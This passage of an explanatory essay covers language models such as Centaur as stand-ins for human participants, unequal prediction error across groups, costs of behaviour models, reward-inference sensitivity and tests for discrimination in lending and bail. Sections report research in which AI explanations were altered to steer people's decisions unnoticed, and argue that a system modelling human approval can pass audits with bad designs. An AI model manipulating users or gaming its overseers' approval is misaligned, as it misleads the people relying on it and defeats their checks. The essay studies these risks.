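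The small models needed larger adapters to match the reproduction. An adapter's rank determines how many parameters it has. At rank 4, only a model of 8 billion parameters was large enough, but at rank 32 or above, 0.6 billion was enough. Fine-tuning reduced the loss far more than increasing the model's size did. It took the loss of the 0.6-billion model from 0.731 to 0.528, while going from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters reduced it by only another 0.019.

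One explanation is that all the models predicted nearly as well as possible. People's choices are partly random, so no model can predict them perfectly. A small model may also be able to learn most of the regularities in 160 familiar experiments. More participants of the same kind would add little, because each doubling of the data helped less than the one before.

On 18 new experiments, size mattered much more. Oh and Gobet compared eight of their models, all with the same adapter rank:

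| Test | Best loss | Worst loss | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.509 | 0.537 | 0.028 |
| New experiments | 0.788 | 1.033 | 0.244 |

All fourteen fine-tuned models beat the best model without fine-tuning on the familiar experiments, but only three did on the new ones. A small model can apparently learn how people behave in tasks it has seen, but needs a larger model's broader knowledge to predict what they will do in an unfamiliar one. Judging a bank's loan files is an unfamiliar task for all these models, so good scores on Psych-101 are weak evidence that they would predict its loan officers' decisions well.

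### Do the models read the task?

A model could predict choices well without using the task. If an officer has approved five files in a row, her past decisions alone give some idea of her next one. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* reports that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in people's earlier choices, and that Centaur beat specialised models even when it was given no description of the task.

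Liu and Ding (2026) made a similar case in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* They took the four tasks that Centaur had predicted best and replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time. A model that followed instructions would have answered J and predicted people's choices badly. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks. When they left only the past choices in the prompt, it beat those models on two. But Centaur did best with the original text, so it was using some of the information they removed.

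Oh and Gobet tested a wider set of 27 experiments, using their own models. They removed one kind of information after another and measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived:

$$R = \frac{\ln k - L_{\text{reduced}}}{\ln k - L_{\text{full}}}$$

where $k$ is the number of possible answers and $\ln k$ is the loss from guessing. With two answers, guessing gives a loss of 0.693. If a model's loss rises from 0.50 to 0.53 when it loses the instructions, it keeps about 84% of its advantage.

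| What the model could read | Average advantage kept |
|---|---|
| Full transcript | 100% |
| Everything except the instructions | 84% |
| Same layout, but with details replaced by phrases such as "some points" | −12% |
| Minimal instructions and past choices only | −26% |

A negative figure means that the model did worse than guessing. Masking what participants saw and the feedback they received accounted for 75.7% of the information lost between the full transcript and the past choices alone. Removing the instructions accounted for 12.5%, and removing the layout accounted for the rest. On average, then, these models used more than just past choices.

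They also shuffled the order of earlier trials. This hardly changed the fine-tuned models' predictions in a task where people judged unrelated sets of objects and the order carried no information. It did change them, as it should, in a task where each offer depended on the previous answer.

The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. Oh and Gobet also found that removing instructions reduces performance only slightly, and that past choices are enough in some tasks, including two that the earlier critics had used, though not across many tasks. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition*, by Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues (2026), gives further support, finding that in nine studies of how programmers understand code, Centaur matched people's answers better than Llama did and relied less on their earlier responses.

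The weak effect of instructions is still a problem for a bank that wants to predict what its officers will do if it starts paying them by results. The files stay the same and only the instructions change, and these models use the instructions less than any other part of the text.

### Predicting the next choice and simulating a whole session

Researchers usually test a stand-in by giving it a real person's choices so far and asking it to predict the next one. When a stand-in replaces participants, it has no real choices to work from, so it must base each new choice on its own earlier ones.

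Suppose a player picks option A 55 times and then, when A stops paying, picks option B 45 times. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice is right about 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But if the model plays the game itself, starting with A, it never switches to B.

Namazova and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in Centaur. In one task, an option paid out 80% of the time for 50 trials and 20% of the time afterwards. Centaur predicted a simulated learner's choices better than Llama, but when it played alone, it adapted to the change less well, and in some runs it never switched. In another task, which was in Centaur's training data, it predicted people's choices about as well as a specialised model. But in its own play, unlike people, it didn't explore more when it had more turns left.

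Binz and colleagues had simulated the same exploration task and reported a good match, with Centaur averaging 54.1 points and people 52.8. Both findings can be true, because similar average scores can come from different patterns of choice. For research on bias, the pattern is usually what matters. A simulated loan officer could approve the same share of files as human officers without reproducing the gambler's fallacy.

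### Why prediction isn't explanation

Some cognitive scientists object that even perfect predictions wouldn't make Centaur a model of the mind. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue that a theory of cognition has to propose a mechanism and rule out some behaviour. No serious theory of memory allows memories to become easier to recall as time passes, but a model like Centaur could learn that pattern as readily as the real pattern. In a later paper, *Zenon's Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2026) add that Centaur's 160 experiments are all the same task, continuing a story about somebody in an experiment.

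Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence for this view in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*. They described a standard planning task to language models other than Centaur, without training them on it. Some matched people's behaviour about as well as Centaur did, so a good match doesn't show that a model makes choices the way people do.

Namazova and colleagues reply, in effect, that a simulator can be useful without explaining anything. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold. A good predictor can also help researchers find an explanation. Binz and colleagues studied how people choose between two products rated by four experts of differing reliability. A language model generated the hypothesis that people count positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. The researchers then looked for choices that Centaur predicted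 well but this rule did not. In those cases, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. The researchers replaced the rule with a weighted average of the two strategies, a simple formula that fitted people's choices as well as Centaur did.

The objection matters most when someone wants to change behaviour. A stand-in might correctly predict that a loan officer will reject a woman's application without showing whether the cause is a false belief about women or a dislike of them. The bank then wouldn't know whether telling the officer women's true repayment rate would help.

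### Why an ordinary chatbot is a worse stand-in

Most people who use a stand-in ask an existing chatbot to answer as a person would, rather than training a model themselves. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) tests whether this is a good idea. It uses Psych-201, a successor to Psych-101 that contains about 26 million responses from about 208,000 participants.

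Base models have only learned to continue text. Post-training, the further training that makes a model a useful assistant, made them worse at predicting people in almost every comparison. The average effects were small, at 0.11 standard deviations for training to follow instructions and 0.14 for training to reason. But in Alibaba's Qwen models, the effect of instruction training grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, even though the base models got better at predicting people.

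The damage was greatest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models pick up human biases from human writing, and that training a model to give correct answers then removes them. Fine-tuning on human choices has the opposite effect. Centaur predicted people 0.28 standard deviations better than its base model did on tasks outside its training data.

*Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2024) found the same tendency earlier in chatbots. It compared models including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus with a large set of human decisions. When the models predicted or simulated people's choices, the results were closer to always picking the option with the highest expected value than real people's choices are.

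A stand-in that is too rational can hide part of a disparity. If an auditor modelled the loan officer who remembered one bad default too vividly with a stand-in that lacked this bias, the auditor would measure a gap in approval rates of 16 points instead of 22.

### Does the model predict each group equally well?

A model can do well on average while doing badly on a small group, so an average score can't show whether accuracy is even across groups. There is reason to expect that it isn't, because Psych-101, as Binz and colleagues acknowledge, leans heavily towards people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries and lacks information on individual differences.

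*Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (Thomas, Straub and colleagues, 2024) showed how a model of one population can fail on another. The researchers trained neural networks either on the online choices that Peterson and colleagues had collected or on choices made in laboratories at two Israeli universities. The error below, calculated from their results, is the typical difference between the predicted and actual share of people choosing a gamble.

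| Trained on | Error on new laboratory problems | Error on new online problems |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory participants | 7 points | 17 points |
| Online participants | 14 points | 11 points |

The online participants' choices were closer to 50/50, even when one gamble was clearly better. Thomas and colleagues suspected that more of them were guessing or making mistakes. Adding guesses and random noise to the laboratory model reduced its error on the online problems from 17 points to 12. A model trained mostly on one demographic group could fail on another in the same way, although the populations here aren't demographic groups and the setting may have mattered as much as the people.

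Telling the model whom it is simulating made little difference to its predictions on Psych-201. When Binz and colleagues added details such as age, gender, nationality and education before each transcript, the accuracy of individual predictions changed by at most 0.02 standard deviations in either direction. The details didn't help even in studies of development, where age is known to affect behaviour.

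Naming a group in a prompt can also produce a caricature of it. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, compared four language models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. They argue that a model learns about a group partly from what outsiders write about it, and that training favours the most likely answer over the full range of answers. Their human studies supported both concerns. Changing the prompts reduced the problems but didn't remove them.

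Simulations seem to work better when the model has detailed information about each person. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues interviewed 1,052 people about their lives and gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered survey questions as that person. The simulations matched people's answers 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. (If people repeated 80% of their answers, the simulations would match 68%.) Accuracy differed less between racial and ideological groups than in simulations based only on demographic descriptions. These results are encouraging, but they mostly concern stated attitudes, and most users of stand-ins have much less information than an interview provides.

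### How unequal error creates a false disparity

Suppose a bank wants to know whether customers in groups A and B are equally likely to choose the cheaper of two loans, and it uses a language model to simulate their choices. The model correctly predicts customers' choices 95% of the time in group A and 80% of the time in group B. Within each group, its accuracy is the same whichever loan the customer would choose. Its average accuracy across the two groups is 87.5%, which seems acceptable.

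If 70% of group B would choose the cheaper loan, the stand-in correctly predicts that choice for 80% of those customers and wrongly predicts it for 20% of the others. The simulated rate is therefore 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%. The same calculation gives 68% for group A.

| Real rate, A | Real rate, B | Simulated rate, A | Simulated rate, B | Real gap | Simulated gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 68% | 62% | 0 | 6 points |
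| 70% | 80% | 68% | 68% | 10 points | 0 |

In the top row, the bank finds a gap that doesn't exist and might conclude that group B needs more help with money. In the bottom row, it misses a real gap of 10 points. Simulating more customers won't help. With 1,000 in each group, the false gap of 6 points is already nearly three times its standard error, and a larger sample would only make it look more certain.

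A stand-in can be equally accurate for two groups and still show a false difference between them, because its errors can go in different directions. Suppose 70% of each group would choose the cheaper loan, and the stand-in predicts 80% of choices correctly in both. If all its errors in group A wrongly predict the cheaper loan, and all its errors in group B wrongly predict the more expensive one, it will show 90% of group A and 50% of group B choosing the cheaper loan. An auditor therefore has to check the direction of the errors in each group as well as their number.

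### Checks before a stand-in replaces participants

All of these checks need some real people doing the actual task. For the loan choice, the bank could use the following:

| Check | Reason to reject the stand-in |
|---|---|
| Predict the choices of real customers whose data played no part in training | It does no better than its base model or a simple formula |
| Hide the terms of the loans but keep the layout | Its accuracy hardly falls |
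| Change only the instructions, for people and stand-in alike | People change their choices and the stand-in doesn't |
| Let it produce whole sessions from its own choices | A well-established effect is missing or much too large |
| Measure the number and direction of errors in each group | The errors could produce the gap under study |
| Give people the same text that the stand-in reads | They choose differently than in the original task |

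The last check addresses another criticism from Orr and colleagues. Centaur receives a written version of each experiment, while the people it is compared with often saw pictures or had to respond within a time limit.

A stand-in that fails the check on group errors can still be somewhat useful if the bank corrects it. The bank asks 200 real customers in each group to choose, measures how far off the stand-in's predictions are for them, and adjusts the simulated rate by that amount. In the top row of the loan example, this would on average raise group A's rate from 68% to 70% and group B's from 62% to 70%, removing the false gap.

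However, the stand-in reduces the number of participants needed much more for group A than for group B. Without it, 200 people would give each group's rate a standard error of 3.2 points. With the correction and a very large number of simulated customers, the standard error falls to 1.6 points for group A but only to 3.1 for group B. The bank could recruit far fewer people from group A, which the stand-in predicts well, but would need almost as many from group B as it would without the stand-in.

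## Estimating the costs before building a model

A bank that wants to model its loan officers can write a formula by hand, infer the officers' biases from their decisions, or use a language model as a stand-in for them. These options need different amounts of data, expert time and computing. Even if a model costs little to build, the bank can lose money by acting on a wrong answer.

### Participants, experts and computing

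Recruiting participants can cost very little. In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) trained models to predict how people respond to an AI system's advice. They paid each participant $1.20, plus a $1 bonus for accuracy above 85%. They recruited 42 to 80 people for each of four tasks, and each person made 15 decisions. Even if everyone had earned the bonus, the largest group would have cost $176 before platform fees. The models predicted 65 to 79% of decisions correctly.

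A model that stands in for people needs far more data, but other researchers have usually already paid to collect it. At Li and Yin's rates, paying the 60,092 participants in Psych-101 would have cost between $72,000 and $132,000. The real figure was probably higher, because each participant made 178 choices on average. Binz and colleagues assembled the larger Psych-201 from data that researchers pooled in an open collaboration.

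Computing is also fairly cheap. Oh and Gobet trained each of their fourteen small stand-ins in 3 to 49 hours on one A100, a data-centre processor. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained Centaur in about five days on the same kind of processor, according to *Centaur*, an early version of their paper. If an A100 rents for 2 dollars an hour, each stand-in would cost 6 to 98 dollars to train, and Centaur about 240.

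Expert time is probably the largest expense, though papers rarely report it. A hand-written model needs someone who knows which formula suits the task. Inferring a bias takes someone who can defend assumptions that can't be tested against the recorded decisions. Using a model as a stand-in for people takes someone to describe the bank's task in words and check the model against real people.

| | Hand-written formula | Bias inferred from choices | Stand-in |
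|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Few or none, if earlier experiments used a similar task | Often hundreds of decisions for each person | About 60,000 in existing data, plus new people for testing |
| Expert time | Choosing the formula and its parameters | Choosing assumptions and testing the method on simulated people | Describing the task and checking for errors in each group |
| Computing | Very little for a simple formula | Minutes to days | Hours to days |
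| Reuse | The formula carries over, but its parameters may not | Needs new data for each person, and often for each task | Good for new people in familiar experiments, poor for new experiments |

### Paying for the computing in advance

Fitting a model means finding the parameter values that best explain the observed choices. This is quick with the noisy-choice formula, which gives the probability of each choice directly. Other models are harder to fit. In a drift-diffusion model, evidence for two options builds up, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold and the person chooses. The simplest version has an exact formula for the probability of each choice and response time, but researchers often have to simulate more complicated versions.

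One earlier method trained a neural network to estimate these probabilities from 150 billion simulated decisions, 100,000 for each of 1.5 million parameter settings. In *Flexible and efficient simulation-based inference for models of decision-making*, Boelts, Lueckmann and colleagues (2022) achieved similar accuracy with 100,000 simulated decisions in total. The earlier method simulated each setting often enough to count how frequently each result occurred. Theirs learns one function for all settings, so simulating one setting also helps to predict the results of similar ones. Once trained, their network takes about four times as long to run, a small drawback given how many fewer simulations it needs.

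Both methods do the heavy computation before using any real data. *Neural Superstatistics for Bayesian Estimation of Dynamic Cognitive Models* (2022) calls this computation "pre-paid", whereas older methods repeat it for every new dataset. But if the bank changes the model, for instance by letting an officer's caution vary with her workload, it normally has to train a new network.

In *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling*, Huang, Schumacher and colleagues (2026) introduced CogFormerV2, a network that avoids much of this retraining. They trained it once, for 24.5 hours on one processor, using 192 million simulated datasets. It can fit 14.6 billion versions of three kinds of decision model. They estimate that training a separate network for each version would take 2.5 hours per version, or 36.5 billion hours in total. At that rate, CogFormerV2 saves time once a team has tried about ten versions.

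CogFormerV2 is convenient but somewhat less accurate than specialised networks. On the drift-diffusion model, its typical error was 0.054, compared with 0.046 for networks trained on a single version. Adding a fourth kind of model took only 6.6% more simulations, but the error on that kind was 0.134, compared with 0.076 for dedicated networks. CogFormerV2 also covers only models of how people accumulate evidence before responding, so a bank couldn't use it to infer an officer's reward function.

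People also change, which limits how far any model can be reused. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* points out that several well-known methods for inferring rewards assume that a person's way of choosing stays fixed. If a new officer learns on the job, the bank will have to refit its model of that officer, even if the model was once accurate.

### When a small error ruins the inferred reward

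Since every model of a person is partly wrong, the bank needs to know how much damage a small error can do. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies this for inverse reinforcement learning. It measures how far a model's choice probabilities are from the person's real ones, and how far the inferred reward function is from the true one.

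In the worst case, when actions lie on a continuous scale, a model can be almost exactly right about a person in every situation and still infer a badly wrong reward function. The squared error in the reward's parameters can exceed half the largest possible value, however small the error in the model.

Suppose a bank officer sets interest rates, and the bank has a record of only one of her decisions, 7.13%. According to the bank's model, a rate near 7.13% suggests that she wants to maximise profit. She wants something quite different, but has an odd attachment to the exact figure 7.13. This attachment affects such a narrow range of rates that the model still describes her overall behaviour almost perfectly. But the recorded decision falls inside that range, so the bank infers the wrong aim.

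Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the person's quirks have to coincide exactly with the recorded actions. They also proved a more encouraging result:

$$\text{average squared error in the reward} \;\le\; \frac{2}{c} \times \text{average error in the model}$$

The number $c$ is larger when a small change in the reward function makes a clearer difference to how well the function explains the choices. Under this guarantee, halving the model's error halves the upper bound on the reward's error.

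The result requires two conditions. The data must have a single best-fitting reward function, which is a strong assumption because several often fit equally well. The person's choices must also respond steadily to rewards, a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla must not switch to vanilla when chocolate becomes more rewarding. Hong and colleagues found that even a simple navigation task can violate this condition.

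Even when the conditions hold, the guarantee can be too loose to help. Suppose a person has a discount factor of 0.90, the model assumes 0.95, and there are two actions with rewards between −1 and 1. Hong and colleagues' formula then gives an upper bound of 40 on the model's average error. An error that large would mean giving the person's usual choice a probability of about $e^{-40}$, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing.

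The experiments are more reassuring than the formula. They simulated people who were shortsighted, overestimated their control, misjudged a spacecraft's thrusters, or were still learning the task. In each case, small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward.

They then collected games of Lunar Lander from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate the pooled play and treated this network as the true human. They tested models that mixed its behaviour with near-optimal play in different proportions. Models with a larger share of human behaviour inferred more accurately where the player was trying to land.

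This was an easy test, because the landing site was the only unknown and every improvement moved the model directly towards the right answer. A bank's progress may be less direct, because it could correct its estimate of an officer's loss aversion while making its estimate of her beliefs worse.

### Which errors matter most

Later theoretical work is more pessimistic. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) object to how Hong and colleagues measured the distance between reward functions. Rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for approving a loan are numerically close, but they lead to opposite decisions. Skalse and Abate instead used a measure based on how reward functions rank possible plans.

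By this measure, they proved that even a tiny error in the assumed discount rate can lead to a badly wrong reward function. Suppose a person discounts by 5% a day, so she is indifferent between 9,500 dollars today and 10,000 tomorrow. A system that assumes 4% values tomorrow's payment at 9,600 dollars today, so to explain her indifference it must infer that something else about waiting costs her 100 dollars. If the sums were a hundred times larger, this imaginary cost would be 10,000 dollars, enough to outweigh her real preferences.

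Skalse and Abate proved a similar result for errors about how actions affect the world. An error in the noise parameter $\beta$ does much less harm. If an officer's $\beta$ is 0.25 and a system assumes 0.5, its estimate of every loan's value is half what it should be, but it still ranks the loans correctly. In their other 2024 paper, Skalse and Abate found that a model that assumes perfectly optimal choices tolerates no misspecification.

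These results don't contradict the Lunar Lander test, because the proofs cover the worst case among all possible reward functions and the test had only one unknown number. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the possible reward functions may avoid some of the problems. A bank could do this by estimating only how much an officer dislikes lending to one group and setting the rest of her reward function from what it already knows. The results also suggest that the bank should spend more on measuring her beliefs and patience than on measuring how noisy her choices are.

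### Costs to other people

Modelling human behaviour requires data about people who may not benefit from the model. The records in the Psych-201 dataset include age, nationality and answers to questionnaires. To check whether a model is equally accurate for every group, an auditor must also know which group each person belongs to. A bank could therefore have to store applicants' ethnicity or religion, which it might otherwise never collect. If the data leaked, the applicants would suffer most of the harm.

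Someone could also use a model of behaviour to steer people. Li and Yin used models to predict how people would respond to an AI system's recommendations and to explanations of how much each detail of a case had affected them. They then altered the explanations, but not the recommendations, to push people towards chosen decisions.

Explanations altered to turn people against particular groups made decisions less fair. The difference in false positives between groups grew when people predicted income and reoffending, and the difference in false negatives grew when they tried to spot biased text. The evidence from a fourth task, on toxic text, was weaker. Participants rated the altered explanations as no less transparent, useful or trustworthy than ordinary ones.

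When the researchers used the same method to help people decide when to trust the AI, accuracy rose in three of the four tasks. But people didn't notice those changes either, so they couldn't tell helpful explanations from harmful ones. The models were only moderately accurate and cost a few hundred dollars in participant payments, so manipulation doesn't require a large budget. Li and Yin conclude that organisations need to protect records of how people interact with AI systems.

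### Whether AI systems should model people at all

*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) argues for more research on artificial general intelligence (AI with broad human-level abilities) that doesn't model human preferences or judgement.

Their main argument is that audits are less reliable when an AI system models humans. Suppose a system designs a city's transport network, and people check the design. If the system models only transport, a design that looks good to them is probably good. If it also models what people tend to approve, it may have found a bad design that looks good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exams instead of the subject, which makes a high score weaker evidence of what the student knows.

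They also worry about programming mistakes. If a bug reversed a system's goal, a puzzle solver might fail harmlessly, but a system with an accurate model of human preferences might pursue what people least want. A system that can predict when people will make mistakes is also better able to manipulate them, as Li and Yin later showed on a small scale.

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that systems without human models would be hard to build and use, because it is difficult to specify people's goals without referring to what people want. Other researchers reply that avoiding human models would make systems less useful, so developers would have to coordinate or accept falling behind. They also argue that how much a system needs to know about people depends mostly on its task. A physics system can learn from human feedback without learning much about psychology, but a marketing system can't.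 Human oversight of a system's reasoning would also teach it something about people, but might make it safer overall.

Today's leading AI systems learn from huge amounts of human writing, so avoiding human models would now require a major change of direction. A bank that wants to measure its officers' biases has to model people, but it can still follow the advice about audits. If it trains an advice system to win officers' approval, it shouldn't treat that approval as evidence that the system's advice is good. It should check something the system wasn't trained to influence, such as whether borrowers repay.

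### When an experiment is cheaper

Suppose a bank with 40 loan officers wants to know whether they treat identical applications differently when the applicant belongs to group B. It could give each officer the same 40 old files, with the applicant's group assigned at random, much as Brock and De Haas did in Turkey, which would produce 1,600 decisions. If officers approve about half the files, the estimated gap in approval rates between groups would have a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, and the bank would have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 7 points.

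At five minutes per file, the experiment would take 133 hours of officers' time, or 6,000 dollars at 45 dollars an hour. With 2,000 dollars for analysis, the total would be 8,000 dollars.

Now suppose building a model costs 16,000 dollars in expert time, and using it to answer each further question costs 1,000 dollars. The bank also has to test the model on real decisions, and the obvious test is the same 8,000-dollar experiment. Answering a single question with the model would therefore cost 24,000 dollars, although the experiment alone would have answered it.

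A model becomes more attractive when the bank has several similar questions. The last column below also allows for mistakes, assuming that a wrong answer costs the bank 50,000 dollars, perhaps on a useless training programme, and that the model is 10 percentage points more likely than an experiment to be wrong on each question after the first. This adds an average of 5,000 dollars to the model's cost for each of those questions.

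| Number of questions | Separate experiments | Model | Model, including extra mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $8,000 | $24,000 | $24,000 |
| 3 | $24,000 | $26,000 | $36,000 |
| 4 | $32,000 | $27,000 | $42,000 |
| 10 | $80,000 | $33,000 | $78,000 |

The model becomes cheaper from the fourth question if the extra mistakes are left out, and from the tenth if they are included. Both figures assume that one test of the model is enough for all the questions. If every new question needs its own experiment to check the model, the model never becomes cheaper.

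The bank may still want a model if it is comparing remedies. Measuring a remedy's effect on the gap takes four times as many decisions as measuring the gap itself with the same precision. At the same rates, each experiment would cost about 26,000 dollars. The bank could use a model to pick the most promising remedy, then run the experiment only on that one.

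## Measuring bias in past human decisions

To measure bias, a bank can randomly assign old applications to its officers and ask them to judge the files again. This kind of experiment doesn't suit courts, where a judge decides whether to release a real defendant after a hearing of a few minutes. Researchers have to measure bias in these decisions from the records, and the same gap between groups can have very different causes.

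### Three sources of discrimination

Economists usually trace discrimination to one of two sources. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) credits the basic models to Becker in 1957 and Phelps in 1972. In Becker's model, employers have a distaste for certain workers, which is called prejudice or taste-based discrimination. In Phelps's model, employers can't observe productivity and use group membership to help estimate it, which is called statistical discrimination. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019) argue in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* that a third source, mistaken beliefs about a group, needs separate treatment.

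Take the loan that earns 20 if the applicant repays and loses 60 otherwise. An officer who approves such a loan for group A might reject it for group B for any of these reasons:

| Source | B's true repayment rate | Rate she believes | Her dislike of lending to B | Value of approving, to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prejudice | 80% | 80% | 8 | −4 |
| Accurate statistical discrimination | 70% | 70% | 0 | −4 |
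| Mistaken belief | 80% | 70% | 0 | −4 |

Prejudice and mistaken beliefs both cost the bank profitable loans, but accurate statistical discrimination saves it money, so some economists call it "efficient". It still harms the 70% of those applicants who would have repaid, and it can be illegal.

The economist Kenneth Arrow objected that prejudice costs employers money, so competition should drive prejudiced employers out of business. Later models partly resolve this objection. When finding workers or jobs is difficult, a few prejudiced employers can lead every employer to make different offers to equally productive people. A gap in one firm's decisions therefore doesn't show that anybody at that firm is prejudiced.

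Mistaken beliefs can come from a lack of information or from a cognitive bias. One such bias is the tendency to exaggerate whatever distinguishes a group. Florida has a higher share of older people than the rest of the United States, so someone may wrongly conclude that most Floridians are old.

### Why choices alone can't separate the sources

Researchers have mostly ignored the third source, inaccurate beliefs. Bohren and colleagues reviewed 105 papers that tested for discrimination, published in ten economics journals between 1990 and 2018. Of these, 49 tried to distinguish prejudice from statistical discrimination, but only seven tested whether the decision-makers' beliefs were accurate.

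Many combinations of preference and belief produce identical decisions. Suppose two officers, one prejudiced against group B and one mistaken about it, estimate creditworthiness on a 100-point scale by averaging an applicant's credit report score with the average they expect for the applicant's group. Both expect an average of 50 for group A and approve A applicants they estimate at 60 or more, so an A applicant needs a report score of 70. The prejudiced officer also expects 50 for group B but requires an estimate of 62 from B applicants. The mistaken officer requires 60 from everyone but thinks group B's average is 46. Both therefore require a report score of 74 from B applicants, and we could not tell the officers apart from any number of decisions based on one report each.

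One solution is to change how much evidence they see. With four reports of the same kind, the group average counts for only a fifth of the estimate:

| | Score needed, one report | Average score needed, four reports |
|---|---|---|
| Group A applicant | 70 | 62.5 |
| Group B applicant, prejudiced officer | 74 | 65 |
| Group B applicant, mistaken officer | 74 | 63.5 |

The mistaken officer's extra demand falls from 4 points to 1 and would disappear with enough reports, while the prejudiced officer's never falls below 2. Bohren and colleagues prove that this method can identify the preference, but not which belief about the group is responsible. The method also requires the additional evidence to be of the same kind. If the bank added employment histories to the credit reports, an officer might consider the histories more reliable for one group, and the ambiguity would return.

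### Asking about beliefs and correcting them

A more direct method is to ask people what they believe. Bohren and colleagues had 589 online participants from the United States and India answer 50 maths questions. Another 577 participants acted as employers. Each saw 20 worker profiles, which gave nationality, gender and age among other details, but no scores. For each profile, they stated the most they would pay to hire the worker. An employer who hired someone earned one cent for each question the worker had answered correctly, minus the wage. The employers then estimated each group's average score.

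| Gap between groups | Wage offered, in cents | Actual correct answers | Correct answers employers expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans minus Indians | −2.1 | +0.7 | −2.7 |
| Men minus women | +1.1 | +3.3 | +1.9 |

Employers offered Americans lower wages than Indians, although the two groups scored about the same. The employers expected Americans to score 2.7 points lower, which more than explains the lower wages. If anything, the remaining difference slightly favours Americans. A researcher who assumed that employers' beliefs were accurate would instead attribute the wage gap to prejudice against Americans. For gender, the same assumption would suggest a prejudice against men worth 2.3 cents, because the wage gap was much smaller than the gap in scores. Using the employers' actual beliefs reduces that estimate to 0.8 cents.

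People might invent beliefs to justify what they have already done. To check for this, the researchers paid half the employers well for accurate estimates. These employers gave nearly the same answers as the rest.

The employers then learned each group's true average and made offers to ten more workers. The wage gap between Indians and Americans halved, which suggests that much of it came from false beliefs. The wage gap between men and women grew from about 1.1 cents to 1.7, because the employers had underestimated the difference in scores. Accurate information can therefore increase a disparity, but it also helps to identify prejudice, as it did with the Chilean loan officers.

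Both methods require access to the people who made the decisions. A researcher who has only ten years of court files can't ask the judges what they believed at the time.

### The outcome test

Becker also proposed a test that uses only what happened after each decision. If a bank holds group B to a stricter standard than group A, the B applicants it only just approves should repay more often than the A applicants it only just approves. The test has to compare these marginal applicants, not everyone the bank approved. *The Problem of Infra-Marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) explains that averages mislead because two groups with different spreads of risk can have different repayment rates even when the bank holds both to the same standard.

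Average repayment rates can also hide discrimination. Suppose half of group A's applicants have a 95% chance of repaying and half have 75%, while in group B the chances are 85% and 75%. A bank approves applicants from A with at least a 75% chance but requires 80% from B. Approved borrowers in both groups repay 85% of the time on average, so comparing the averages shows no discrimination. But the marginal borrowers, the riskiest ones approved, repay 75% of the time in A and 85% in B.

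*Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, by Arnold, Dobbie and Yang, identifies defendants at the margin by using the almost random assignment of bail judges in Miami and Philadelphia. Lenient and strict judges see similar defendants, so the extra people whom a lenient judge releases are the marginal ones. In the 2017 version of the paper, release raised the chance of rearrest by 24.6 percentage points for marginal white defendants and 4.9 for marginal Black defendants. The difference of 19.8 points (the figures are rounded) implies that judges held Black defendants to a stricter standard. A simple comparison of averages had suggested, if anything, bias against white defendants.

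The outcome test can't detect accurate statistical discrimination, because a judge who applies one standard to correct predictions passes it however large the gap in release rates between groups. It also can't distinguish prejudice from error. *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making* (Hull, 2021) explains that failing the test shows that a judge isn't ranking people by an accurate prediction of the outcome. According to a summary by the Becker Friedman Institute, the cause could be biased beliefs or systematic mistakes.

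Arnold, Dobbie and Yang think mistaken stereotypes explain their result better than racial animus does, because Black and white judges showed similar bias and experienced judges showed less than inexperienced ones. This evidence is reasonable but indirect, and the comparison of Black and white judges was very imprecise.

Researchers also disagree about what should count as bias. Suppose a judge is harsher on people charged with possessing crack than on those charged with possessing powdered cocaine, although the charge doesn't predict misconduct. If Black defendants are more likely to face crack charges, the judge in effect holds them to a stricter standard, and Hull's definition counts this as racial bias. Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy's definition in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making* doesn't count it, because the judge treats Black and white defendants with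 the same charge alike.

### How much of a release gap is discrimination?

In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022) aim to measure the racial gap in release rates that judges create, whatever its source. They compare release rates between Black and white defendants who would miss a court date or be rearrested if released, and separately between those who would not. This resembles equalised odds, but the two gaps are averaged into one figure.

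The obstacle is the selective labels problem. Nobody finds out what a detained defendant would have done. An invented case shows how to get round this:

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release rate among people who would not offend | 80% | 74% | 6 points |
| Release rate among people who would offend | 60% | 54% | 6 points |
| Share who would offend if released (the group's risk) | 30% | 40% | |
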